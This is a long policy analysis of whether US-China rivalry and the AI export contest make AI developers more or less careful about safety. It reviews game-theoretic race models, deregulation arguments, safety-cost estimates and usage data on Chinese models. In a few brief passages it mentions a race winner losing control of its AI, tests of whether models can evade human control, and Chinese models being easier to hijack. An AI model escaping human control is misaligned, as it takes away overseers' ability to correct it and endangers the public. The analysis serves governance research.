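In *Racing to the Precipice*, a smaller lead always reduces safety when capabilities are public. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) get a different result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, because they let the competitors wait. In their model, two states gradually learn more about a risky technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Losing the race is bad for a state, but a disaster is worse and hurts both.

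A laggard that has learned as much as the leader can match its earlier performance with less risk. Catching up therefore gives it more to compete with and less need to gamble. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the result depends on how hostile the two sides are and how capable the laggard is:

| Situation | What the laggard does while behind | What happens to the shared risk if it catches up |
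|---|---|---|
| Enmity is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable | It does not use the risky technology | It rises |
| Enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable | It cuts corners for a chance to win | It falls |

Under this model, American chip controls could raise or lower the risk. If they push Chinese developers so far behind that cutting corners no longer offers a chance of winning, the shared risk falls. If Chinese developers are behind but can still compete, the controls could encourage the gambling that makes a race dangerous. The model doesn't establish whether a gap of about six months is large enough to lower the risk. Stafford and colleagues warn against simply concluding that outsiders should widen or narrow the gap. Lower enmity never raises the risk in their model, so they suggest that building trust may work better.

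They also find that safety research can make disaster more likely. In one of their examples, with low enmity and one state behind, both states avoid the most powerful version they can build if each attempt has a risk of disaster just above 20%. If research lowers that risk to just below 17%, both start using it, and the chance that the race ends in disaster goes up. Further improvements reduce the danger, because both states are already using that version. A partial fix is more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states are then more likely to be taking the risk already.

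### What one side can achieve alone

In a prisoner's dilemma, a careful competitor gains little unless its rival is careful too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this for three AI developers, starting when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ending when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the developers race. It takes 69 months under a common limit on the computing each devotes to improving capability, which leaves more time for safety research.

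In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if developers race at full speed and 4.1% if a common rule holds them all to a slower pace. If every developer kept racing but devoted a quarter of its computing to safety, the chance would fall only to 53.6%. A single developer that adopts the slower pace lowers the chance much less than a common rule does, because its rivals slow down only partly.

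The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate of the real risk. Gan also set the strength of competition in his model to produce the racing speed he had assumed. His results are better evidence about how the parts of a race interact than about how dangerous AI is.

One of his findings, relevant to open models, is that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and they would all slow to the common pace out of self-interest. Today's open-weight releases fall well short of that, because they come after a delay and developers can release a model without explaining how they made it.

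*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines restraint between two countries. If the country behind keeps racing, some limits on the leader lower its own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the world's overall chance of one. This complicates the case for one government going first, and it is close to what opponents of regulation in Washington argue. Both countries are better off if both show restraint.

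### Mutually assured deregulation

Governments can also weaken safety by declining to regulate AI. The underlying belief is that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, which Abiri (2025) calls the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, describes a process driven by fear in both the United States and China. In his account, officials and companies present the rival as close behind and determined to overtake. A proposed rule then seems to help the other country, and its supporters have to show that it will not give up the lead. When one government drops or delays a rule, the other has a new reason to do the same. International talks end in declarations of principle because neither side wants to bind itself. He adds that belief in this threat persists because it suits companies, which would rather avoid oversight,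 and politicians, who like a simple story.

Abiri argues that sacrificing safety for a lead makes sense only if a lead gained through deregulation lasts, rules slow innovation substantially, and the lead helps national security more than the lost safety harms it. He rejects all three assumptions.

His evidence on the first is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This evidence was strong in 2025 but is weaker now that the gap is about six months and may be widening, though six months is still a short lead.

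On the second, he says companies find good rules helpful because such rules reduce uncertainty. He also notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, so it is indirect evidence about AI.

He objects to the third, arguing that careless development creates dangers at home as well as abroad. An unsafe model can help people spread disinformation or make biological weapons, whichever country built it.

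Abiri's argument does not fit neatly with the race models, which assume that safety slows a competitor down. If good rules barely slow a country down, the two governments are giving up safety for little gain because of a mistaken belief, and better evidence could change their minds. If the rules do slow a country down, evidence will not be enough, and each government will want the other to accept the same rules.

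Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry about three risks of a race to build AI far more intelligent than people. A country that joins the race may lose it. The race may also start a war, for example if one side fears that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. Finally, the winner may lose control of the AI it has built, and a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation would increase this third risk.

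They argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could provoke the race it fears losing. AI capabilities are harder to measure than stocks of missiles or planes, so each government may overestimate the other's progress. Exports play little part in their argument. Sales abroad would add to these dangers mainly if governments came to see each contract as a step towards global dominance.

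### What the models leave out

The most obvious objection to a model with a single prize is that competition for AI exports has no fixed end, so an exporter that loses one contract can bid for the next. This also suggests a low value for enmity (e), since losing the ministry's business is far less bad than a global disaster. With enmity of 0.1 and a lead of 0.2, *Racing to the Precipice* predicts total safety.

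But the model also assumes that the company loses everything in a disaster. A company may suffer little if the victims are strangers who cannot trace the harm to its product. Safety depends on how bad losing to a rival is for the company compared with how bad a disaster is for it. If the company bears only a tenth of the harm, enmity of 0.1 has the same effect as enmity of 1, and safety in the example falls back to 0.2. The low stakes of a single contract therefore offer some reassurance about product safety but much less about public safety.

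Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, replace the single prize with continuous profits. Each of two companies earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's rises. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the more capable company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each can speed up, slow down or pause at any time.

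If the risk is low, a race at full speed is the only stable outcome of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. If it is high, the companies hold back out of self-interest, without any government telling them to. In between, either outcome is possible, depending largely on what each company expects of the other. The fear of losing future profits can therefore prevent a race, although continuing sales alone do not. A low risk is still a problem if it accumulates over a long race. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

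Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. If companies can hide new capabilities until they release a product, a company that breaks an informal truce can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level only once, so a team may learn that a rival is close but cannot use that knowledge to punish a rival for cheating. American and Chinese companies release new models several times a year, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's version.

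Another objection is that a tiny advantage rarely wins everything. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a smoother rule, in which a small lead raises the chance of winning only slightly when the technology is uncertain. It argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, assuming that racing is 85% safe.

In an example with invented odds, two equal countries each have an even chance of winning if both hold back, and one that races alone has a 70% chance but risks disaster. A country values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. If its rival holds back, a country can expect 0.75 from holding back too and about 0.72 from racing, so holding back is better. If the rival's success were worth nothing, holding back would yield 0.5 and racing about 0.6. The better choice therefore depends on how much more a country values its own success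 than its rival's. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, two equal rivals would take no precautions whether each valued the other's success at 0.5 or at nothing.

Export markets seem closer to the smoother rule. Many countries want to mix American and Chinese products, so a supplier with a slightly better model will not win every customer. A slight advantage may still decide a single large tender with a fixed deadline.

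The race models also treat safety as one number, and most leave out customers who care about it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) includes both customers and the supply chain. In its model, one developer provides an AI model to several competing companies, which build products with it. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Such mistakes damage an agency's reputation or lead to fines, and either the agency or the developer can reduce the mistakes with more safety training.

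Competition between agencies that build applications on a developer's AI model generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may invest too little, because the agencies receive part of the benefit and its fees do not recover all of it. In an export market, agencies could therefore build their applications carefully on a model whose developer has invested too little in safety.

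Tsoy analyzes only smaller errors that more training data can fix, not catastrophes, and he assumes that safety training does not make an AI model less useful. *Racing to the Precipice* is limited too, because it leaves out ordinary customers. Tsoy finds that a required minimum level of safety raises investment, but that a strict minimum cuts profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

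## The case that the export contest is not what decides safety

Some researchers doubt that a supplier's safety depends heavily on what its foreign rival does, an assumption shared by those who expect a race to the top and those who expect a race to the bottom. Safety work may cost too little for rivalry to affect it, American companies may feel more pressure from one another than from China, or each government may act on AI safety for its own protection. If so, the United States and China could compete for every foreign contract without much effect on how safe their models are.

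### The cost of safety work

A company has little to gain from skipping work that costs almost nothing. Wilson made this point only about tests. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2025), makes a broader cost estimate based on legislation in California and New York that calls for the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

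Alexander estimated the annual budgets of two non-profits that run similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do the same work, and assumed its next large model would cost at least $25 billion to train, which puts the tests at no more than 0.1% of the training cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total ten times higher, or about 1%. He then added another 1% for the demands he expected next, outside audits and chips that report their location.

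| Estimate | What it covers | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, for Google's Gemini | Tests costing $235,000 | 0.12% |
| Wilson, for OpenAI's GPT-4 | The same tests | 0.3% |
| Alexander | Tests costing $25 million | 0.1% |
| Alexander | Tests, complexity, staff and delay | 1% |
| Alexander | All of this, plus audits and chip location | 2% |

Alexander's tests cost about a hundred times as much as Wilson's, but the shares are similar because he assumes a far more expensive model.

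He then argued that selling advanced chips to China would shrink the US lead in computing power far more than safety rules would. If the United States has ten times China's computing power, rules that raise training costs by 2% reduce its effective advantage to about 9.8 times. In a projection he cited from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the United States would add ten times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling continued, but only about twice as much if it also sold China advanced chips.

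Alexander treats a tenfold advantage as a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time, the 2% cost would shorten the US lead by three to six days, while a fall in the advantage from tenfold to twofold would shorten it by about 70%. Newer estimates of the advantage range from about sevenfold in The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* to 16-fold between the leading companies in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, but a 2% cost barely changes either figure.

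Rohit Krishnan, in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, replies that a company can't separate safety work from everything else it does. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of its 80,000 employees, but he thinks it slows the business by far more than 2.5%. Safety staff could likewise slow everyone's work, and more compliance might deter talented young researchers. Rules also tend to grow, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the September 11 attacks.

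Krishnan doesn't measure the slowdown, and he accepts that the lawyers also prevent harm. But the slowdown wouldn't have to be large to matter. If safety rules made American development 10% slower, the United States would lose more than a month of progress each year, instead of a few days.

The estimates also leave out most of what a company loses when a test goes badly. Suppose a model costs 1,000 to train and earns 200 a month. Testing at 1% of the training cost comes to 10. Delaying the release by a month to fix a fault costs 200, and turning away a tenth of customers as too risky costs 20 every month. If the company decides the model is too dangerous to sell, it loses everything the model would have earned. Alexander's 1% includes some delay, but not refused sales or withheld models.

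David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, worries about delay. He said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

But releasing models later might not shrink the American lead by the full length of the delay. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind, about twice as far as they are now, if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would have to learn from older ones, and the gap might stay about the same. The American companies would still lose sales during the delay. ChinaTalk expects them to take a loss but doubts that all the missing revenue would go to Chinese companies.

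For exports, a bigger gap in the estimates may be that they leave out the cost of making applications safe. Alexander considers only the developers of large models. He thinks rules on applications can be much more burdensome, and gives the example of a 2024 Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to check every year whether their AI discriminates. He also expects China to compete hardest in applications. A company that sells a health ministry an AI assistant for medical records may have to test it in several languages and check how it handles local medicines, which could use up much of the revenue from a small contract. The company would still be tempted to skip this work even if tests on the underlying model were cheap.

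### Competition among American companies

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argues that the real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, is mostly between American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes him as saying that the idea of such a race between the US and China for global dominance remains in important respects "a fiction".

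Revenue figures give this view some support. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Revenue understates Chinese competition, though, because a customer who downloads a free model may pay its developer nothing.

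If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, companies may be using China as an argument for policies they already wanted. Transformer gives several examples:

- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun a huge AGI project and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on innovation could make America fall behind Chinese competitors. He was testifying after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data.
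- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the government's AI plan, and did so in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules.
- Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, also finds that industry witnesses often appealed to competition and hostility between countries. These examples show that the argument is convenient, but they don't show that the people who make it are insincere, and Transformer accepts that some of them believe it.

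The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view is that people in power seem to believe in the race too. Transformer cites Axios reporters who found that President Biden's senior officials kept bringing up China in private conversations. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because he wants to keep the American lead. Even Amodei, who wants to pace AI development, says the lead over China limits how far the United States can slow down.

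The race that officials believe in is also partly about exports. Sacks has defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". American AI companies also face commercial pressure from China. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are "definitely vulnerable" to cheaper competitors, many of which are Chinese.

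New releases do not show whether American AI companies are competing mainly with Chinese companies or with each other. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* counts 16 models from ten Chinese companies in September 2026, and at least 10 to 12 models and variants from the big American companies. The heads of four American companies endorsed a slower pace that month, but the companies were launching products again in early October, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Anthropic's new small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs about 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5. Anthropic may have been responding to OpenAI, free Chinese models, or both.

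An argument can also weaken safety whether or not the people making it are sincere. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". In this case, rivalry with China affected safety only if the warning won votes that the bill's opponents could not have won by talking about jobs or innovation. Evidence of lobbying alone can't show whether it did.

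### AI safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects each country to develop AI and try to reduce its dangers because it considers this essential to its own security, "regardless of what the other does". He therefore thinks the most important decisions will take place within each country, guided by national and political self-interest. He calls this approach "AI safety in parallel".

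Sheehan still wants the two governments to talk, though he treats a binding agreement as a bonus. They could warn each other about new threats and share ways to test whether a model can design a pathogen or evade human control. If a technique made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it. Officials could also learn how well the other side understands a danger, which requires less trust than believing its promises. But he would walk away if China offered safety measures only in return for looser chip controls, because he expects half-hearted measures to fail.

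The proposal is politically easier than a treaty, and China's record suggests that an AI industry can grow under regulation. But Sheehan also says that leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume it has none and is racing recklessly. If that assumption leads them to cut their own safeguards, each country's decisions depend on the other's. Information about those safeguards could weaken this dependence, but the need for it suggests that the two countries' safety efforts are not fully separate.

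Self-interest also has limits as a motive. A government may not fund safeguards that mostly protect foreigners, and it will not spend money to prevent a danger it doesn't believe in. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, and want the United States to work on safety both alone and with other countries. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops.

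### How large a lead is large enough

Governments might also respond more to fear of a rival than to the rival's actual progress. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, made this argument in December 2026. She had asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States must be before it can slow down. None had a clear answer, and she concluded from their policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

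Qian thinks no American lead will be enough while people judge it by how threatened they feel. Chinese models have remained months behind on general tests, but American observers can always find another Chinese advantage. She examines six: talent, electricity, data, commercial success, use of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy. She finds that people often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, or resources for useful capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

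Some Chinese developers are less confident of overtaking US companies than American officials fear. Justin Lin, as head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

Qian's argument leads to a different conclusion from the race models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so with enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives safety of 0.4 and a lead of 0.5 gives complete safety. Qian uses no formula, but the argument can be illustrated by subtracting from the lead a margin for advantages the leader fears its rival may have. If the margin is 0.1 when the lead is 0.2, safety is (0.2 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.2. If the lead then grows to 0.5 and the margin to 0.4, safety is still 0.2. The United States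 could therefore lengthen its lead through tighter chip controls and be no more careful than before.

The fear may be reasonable, because benchmarks can miss important abilities and a rival could steal a model. Benchmarks also cover only some of what customers want. Graham Webster, in *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, points out that Chinese models lead for a user who needs strong performance and wants to run the model without the developer's permission. The health ministry might be such a user. A bigger American lead on benchmarks would not change the Chinese models' advantage for that user.

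Exports also matter in Qian's argument. China's commercial success and the popularity of its open-weight models are two of the advantages that worry Americans. Chinese sales abroad could therefore make Washington less cautious, even if they did not bring Chinese developers closer to the frontier.

The claim that no lead will ever be enough is hard to test while the gap is about six months. Washington's response to a doubling of the gap would be more informative. It would support the race models if officials then accepted longer tests and later releases, and Qian if they found new reasons to hurry.

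### What would separate the three positions

The best test would be a change in Chinese competition abroad while conditions in the United States stayed much the same. The November 2026 rule on rented computing may provide such a test if it delays Chinese releases. If rivalry raises safety, the delay should make American suppliers less careful with foreign customers, who would have fewer alternatives. If rivalry lowers safety, suppliers should test for longer and keep more safeguards. If the export contest matters little, their behavior should not change much.

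Researchers could also compare how American companies respond to American and Chinese competitors. If a company shortens its tests when another American company is about to release a model, but not when a Chinese company is, the domestic race is probably the stronger influence. If it runs the same tests in both cases, and also when no rival is close to a release, the tests may take too little time and money to be worth cutting. Sheehan's account would gain support if a government tightened its rules after discovering a danger at home while its rival did nothing.

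An accident or a new law could change safeguards at the same time and confuse the result. Researchers could allow for this by comparing foreign markets with customers who would never buy a Chinese model, such as US defence agencies. The comparison would work best for filters and access limits, which a company can set separately for each customer.

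## Whether foreign buyers pay for safety

The commercial argument's first premise is that buyers will give up something, such as a low price, for a safer product. Sales figures are only a rough test of this, because a safer model usually differs from its competitors in other ways too.

Suppose the health ministry can pay $100,000 a year for an American assistant or $10,000 for a Chinese one. Its choice shows whether the American assistant's extra accuracy, speed and safety are together worth another $90,000 a year to it, but not how much the safety is worth on its own. The ministry might value the extra safety at $50,000 a year and still buy the Chinese assistant.

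A choice experiment can measure how much buyers value safety apart from a product's other features. Researchers offer buyers pairs of imaginary products that differ only in price and one other feature, and see how much more the buyers will pay for that feature. If half of a group of hospitals would pay at least $30,000 more to cut wrong answers from 2% to 1%, the median value they place on that improvement is $30,000. Usage figures and companies' explanations of their choices are less precise, but they show how much price matters.

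### Who uses Chinese models

US companies are among the foreign customers of Chinese AI developers, and they have more reason than most to distrust those developers. If distrust reduces Chinese developers' sales anywhere, it should do so in the United States.

Many of the figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to different models and counts the tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens, found that the weekly share of Chinese open models rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* cites CNBC figures that put Chinese models above 30% in every week after February 8, 2026, with a peak of 46%. Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*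 puts the share close to 60% by August. The three most popular models in October were all Chinese, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

Several similar figures are easy to confuse. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* gives a Bloomberg estimate for US companies only. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites 60% as the share of American requests that went to open-weight models from any country, "most of them Chinese". If a tenth of those requests went to non-Chinese models, Chinese open-weight models would account for 54% of American requests.

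OpenRouter covers a small and unusual part of the market. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* describes OpenRouter's users as mainly independent developers, and people who sign up for a service that makes switching easy probably care more than most about price. According to SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, OpenRouter handled about three trillion tokens a day, equal to about 2% of China's total of 140 trillion at the time. Its data also leave out everyone who downloads a model and runs it privately, so they may understate how widely companies use Chinese models.

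Other measures cover different customers. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) tracks requests from working applications on a similar service and values them at each developer's list price. CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* gives an estimate for start-ups seeking money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm's own *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* is based on a survey of chief information officers at large companies. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the models scientists use in their papers.

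| Customers | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teams on Vercel, July 2026 | Share going to four Chinese developers: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu | 36% of tokens, 8.6% of spending |
| Start-ups, 2025 | Share using Chinese open models | 16% to 24% |
| Large companies | Share using each supplier's models in production | OpenAI 78%, Anthropic 44% |
| Scientists | Chinese share of open-weight use, in papers that used a single family of models | 60.5% |

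Martin Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who gave the often-quoted start-up figure of 80%, later explained that he meant 80% of the 20% to 30% of applicants that use open models.

Chinese models seem to be most popular among start-ups, independent developers and researchers, while large companies still rely heavily on American suppliers. OpenAI's open model appears in only 0.7% of papers and Google's in 1.9%, so openness alone does not explain which models scientists choose.

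Worldwide figures mostly count downloads, which are weak evidence of what users value because a user gives up nothing for a free download. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart in January 2025. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), total downloads of Chinese open models had passed those of American ones by August 2025, and the Chinese lead had grown to more than 400 million by March 2026. Sensor Tower estimates in Fortune (2026) put downloads of Moonshot's Kimi app at more than 930,000 in the week after a new model came out in July 2026, with only about 86,000 of them in the United States.

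Some American allies and partners have built on Chinese models too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives three examples. Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government partly funded, is built on DeepSeek V3. The company Abeja also received Japanese government money for a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen as well.

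None of this reliably predicts what a health ministry in Africa, the Gulf or Latin America would buy. Ministries usually buy finished applications through tenders and may never learn which model those applications use.

### What companies told Congress

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Over seven months, the committees collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

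According to Uren, all three said they choose models for performance, cost, response time and flexibility, and that Chinese models compete well on each. An American model can cost up to 30 times as much per token as a Chinese one when used through a developer's online service. Airbnb told the committees that open-weight models give it "full flexibility", compared with "limited flexibility" from proprietary ones. Anysphere used a Kimi model as the base for its own coding model. The committees concluded that cost, customisation and nearly frontier-level performance drive adoption, and that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.

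Safety is not among the companies' four criteria, but a company could still rule out models it considers unsafe before comparing the rest on price. DoorDash seems to provide much of the safety itself. It told the committees that it treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted, checks the files for tampering, and relies on several overlapping guardrails. A company that does this has less reason to pay a developer extra for a safer model.

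The committees were not neutral. When the two Republican chairmen announced the inquiry, they already claimed that the companies' choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that is not neutral either, cited Chinese experts who accused the lawmakers of protecting expensive American products (*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash*).

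The chairmen's bias probably matters less for the finding about motives. They want companies to stop using Chinese models, so they had little to gain by acknowledging that the models are cheap and work well. They had conceded much the same in their letter to DoorDash, which IANS's *American company faces China AI scrutiny* quotes.

A bigger problem is that the committees chose only companies that already used Chinese models. A bank that had rejected those models as unsafe would not have been in the sample, so the report cannot show how often safety decides a purchase. The three companies also knew that the committees disapproved, which gave them a reason to emphasise their precautions.

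The price comparison also needs care because estimates vary widely. An OpenRouter employee told CNBC that Chinese open models are usually 60% to 90% cheaper, which means that American ones cost 2.5 to 10 times as much. Sinolytics puts the figure at 89 times, but it compares one of DeepSeek's cheapest models with an expensive Claude model that does harder work. The committees' figure of 30 times falls between these estimates and leaves out the cost of running a downloaded model on a company's own machines.

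Uren calls the committees' account of the risks "a bit handwavy". The committees warn that ordinary tests may miss dangerous behaviour in Chinese models, but he points out that this is probably true of any AI system. The report has a classified annex, which outsiders cannot check.

### Paying for fewer errors

Some buyers pay much more for models that make fewer mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic's models handled 29.8% of the tokens on Vercel's service but accounted for 65.1% of the spending. Anthropic's average price per token was therefore about 4.4 times that of its competitors ((65.1 ÷ 29.8) ÷ (34.9 ÷ 70.2)). These customers weren't technically locked in to Anthropic, because switching models on the service takes a one-line change.

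Anthropic's customers may be paying this premium for capability rather than safety. Vercel attributes the premium to work that cheaper models can't do. Anthropic also received more than 80% of the spending on coding agents, which depend on skill as well as reliability.

Jon Gordner, whose start-up Comment.io makes a document editor for programmers and AI agents, said that the small saving from a cheaper model would not justify weeks of extra work to correct its errors, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. He added that American companies currently subsidise their subscriptions, so he was not yet paying the full difference in price.

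Other buyers find that the cheaper models make few enough mistakes. Lindy, a start-up that sells AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says this saves millions. One buyer told Fortune that Chinese models were "pretty close on code and research" and good enough at a small fraction of the price. DoorDash sends the harder tasks in its internal code reviews to an American frontier model and the simpler ones to Kimi. The company says this costs less than its earlier system and performs better.

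So product safety affects purchases, but mainly among customers who notice errors quickly and bear the consequences themselves. A programmer whose code fails has to fix it. The health ministry might not notice a wrong dose for months, and the patient would bear most of the harm. The ministry would therefore have a weaker financial reason than Gordner to buy the more accurate model, even though a wrong dose is much more serious than failed code.

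Buyers seem to give less weight to failures that only an attacker would cause. Independent tests have found Chinese models much easier to hijack than American ones, but Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* concludes that the Chinese models still win customers "largely on price". The paper uses this result to argue that American developers should release more open models. Some buyers may not know about the tests, while others, such as DoorDash, add their own protections.

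### Distrust of the supplier

Governments have given up cheap AI because they did not trust the supplier. Several restricted DeepSeek within weeks of its rise in January 2025:

- Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company gave what the authority considered inadequate answers about its practices.
- Australia removed DeepSeek's products from government devices, citing an unacceptable security risk.
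- South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the app. It let them resume in April 2025, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy.

A US Department of Homeland Security order bars DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The House chairmen want to extend the ban to all Chinese-developed models, and to cover federal contractors and sensitive functions in power, water and other critical infrastructure.

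These governments were worried about data and security, not about how often DeepSeek gives wrong answers. South Korea's case offers some support for the fourth premise of the commercial argument, because DeepSeek changed its practices after losing access to a market. But a regulator forced that change, and customers had been downloading the app anyway.

The restrictions have not stopped DeepSeek from growing elsewhere. Its share of tokens on Vercel's service rose from less than 1% in April 2026 to a quarter in July. Governments are also inconsistent in their distrust. Reuters reported that a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

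Companies often respond to distrust of Chinese models by changing who runs them. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service and called it "very good, fast and cheap". He said Airbnb seldom used OpenAI's latest models in production because other models were faster and cheaper. After Congress began asking questions, Airbnb told CNBC that its use of Chinese models was "limited" and that it ran them only through certified providers in the United States.

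When an American provider runs the Chinese model, customers' data doesn't have to go to China, and Beijing cannot switch the service off. Airbnb so avoided two of its main reasons to distrust the supplier without paying for an American model. The Chinese developer only had to release the weights, without becoming more trustworthy. But the arrangement does nothing about slanted answers or behaviour the developer has hidden in the model.

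Having an open model's weights also doesn't guarantee access to the next version. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that China is repeating Huawei's telecom equipment strategy by giving the models away, selling the products around them and profiting from the dependence that follows. The House chairmen point out that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Few buyers appear to be paying to avoid this risk.

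American suppliers can lose trust too. In June 2026 an export-control order suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for about three weeks. After it returned on July 1, its daily use on Vercel soon matched the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had never used it before. Some earlier customers may have left because they no longer trusted the supply, while others may have moved to a different Anthropic model and seen no reason to move back.

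The Trump administration is considering requiring companies that use Chinese models, such as Airbnb, to say so on their websites. The plan, which the Treasury Department and the White House science office have discussed, would rely on ordinary customers' distrust of these models. Three people told Reuters that the aim is to discourage the models' use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. In November 2026 it was unclear whether the idea had much support within the administration.

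Companies behave as though some customers would mind if a product were built on a Chinese model. Anysphere launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 and disclosed only afterwards that it had built it on Kimi, a Chinese model (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). If the government required companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, researchers could compare sales before and after disclosure to estimate how many customers leave.

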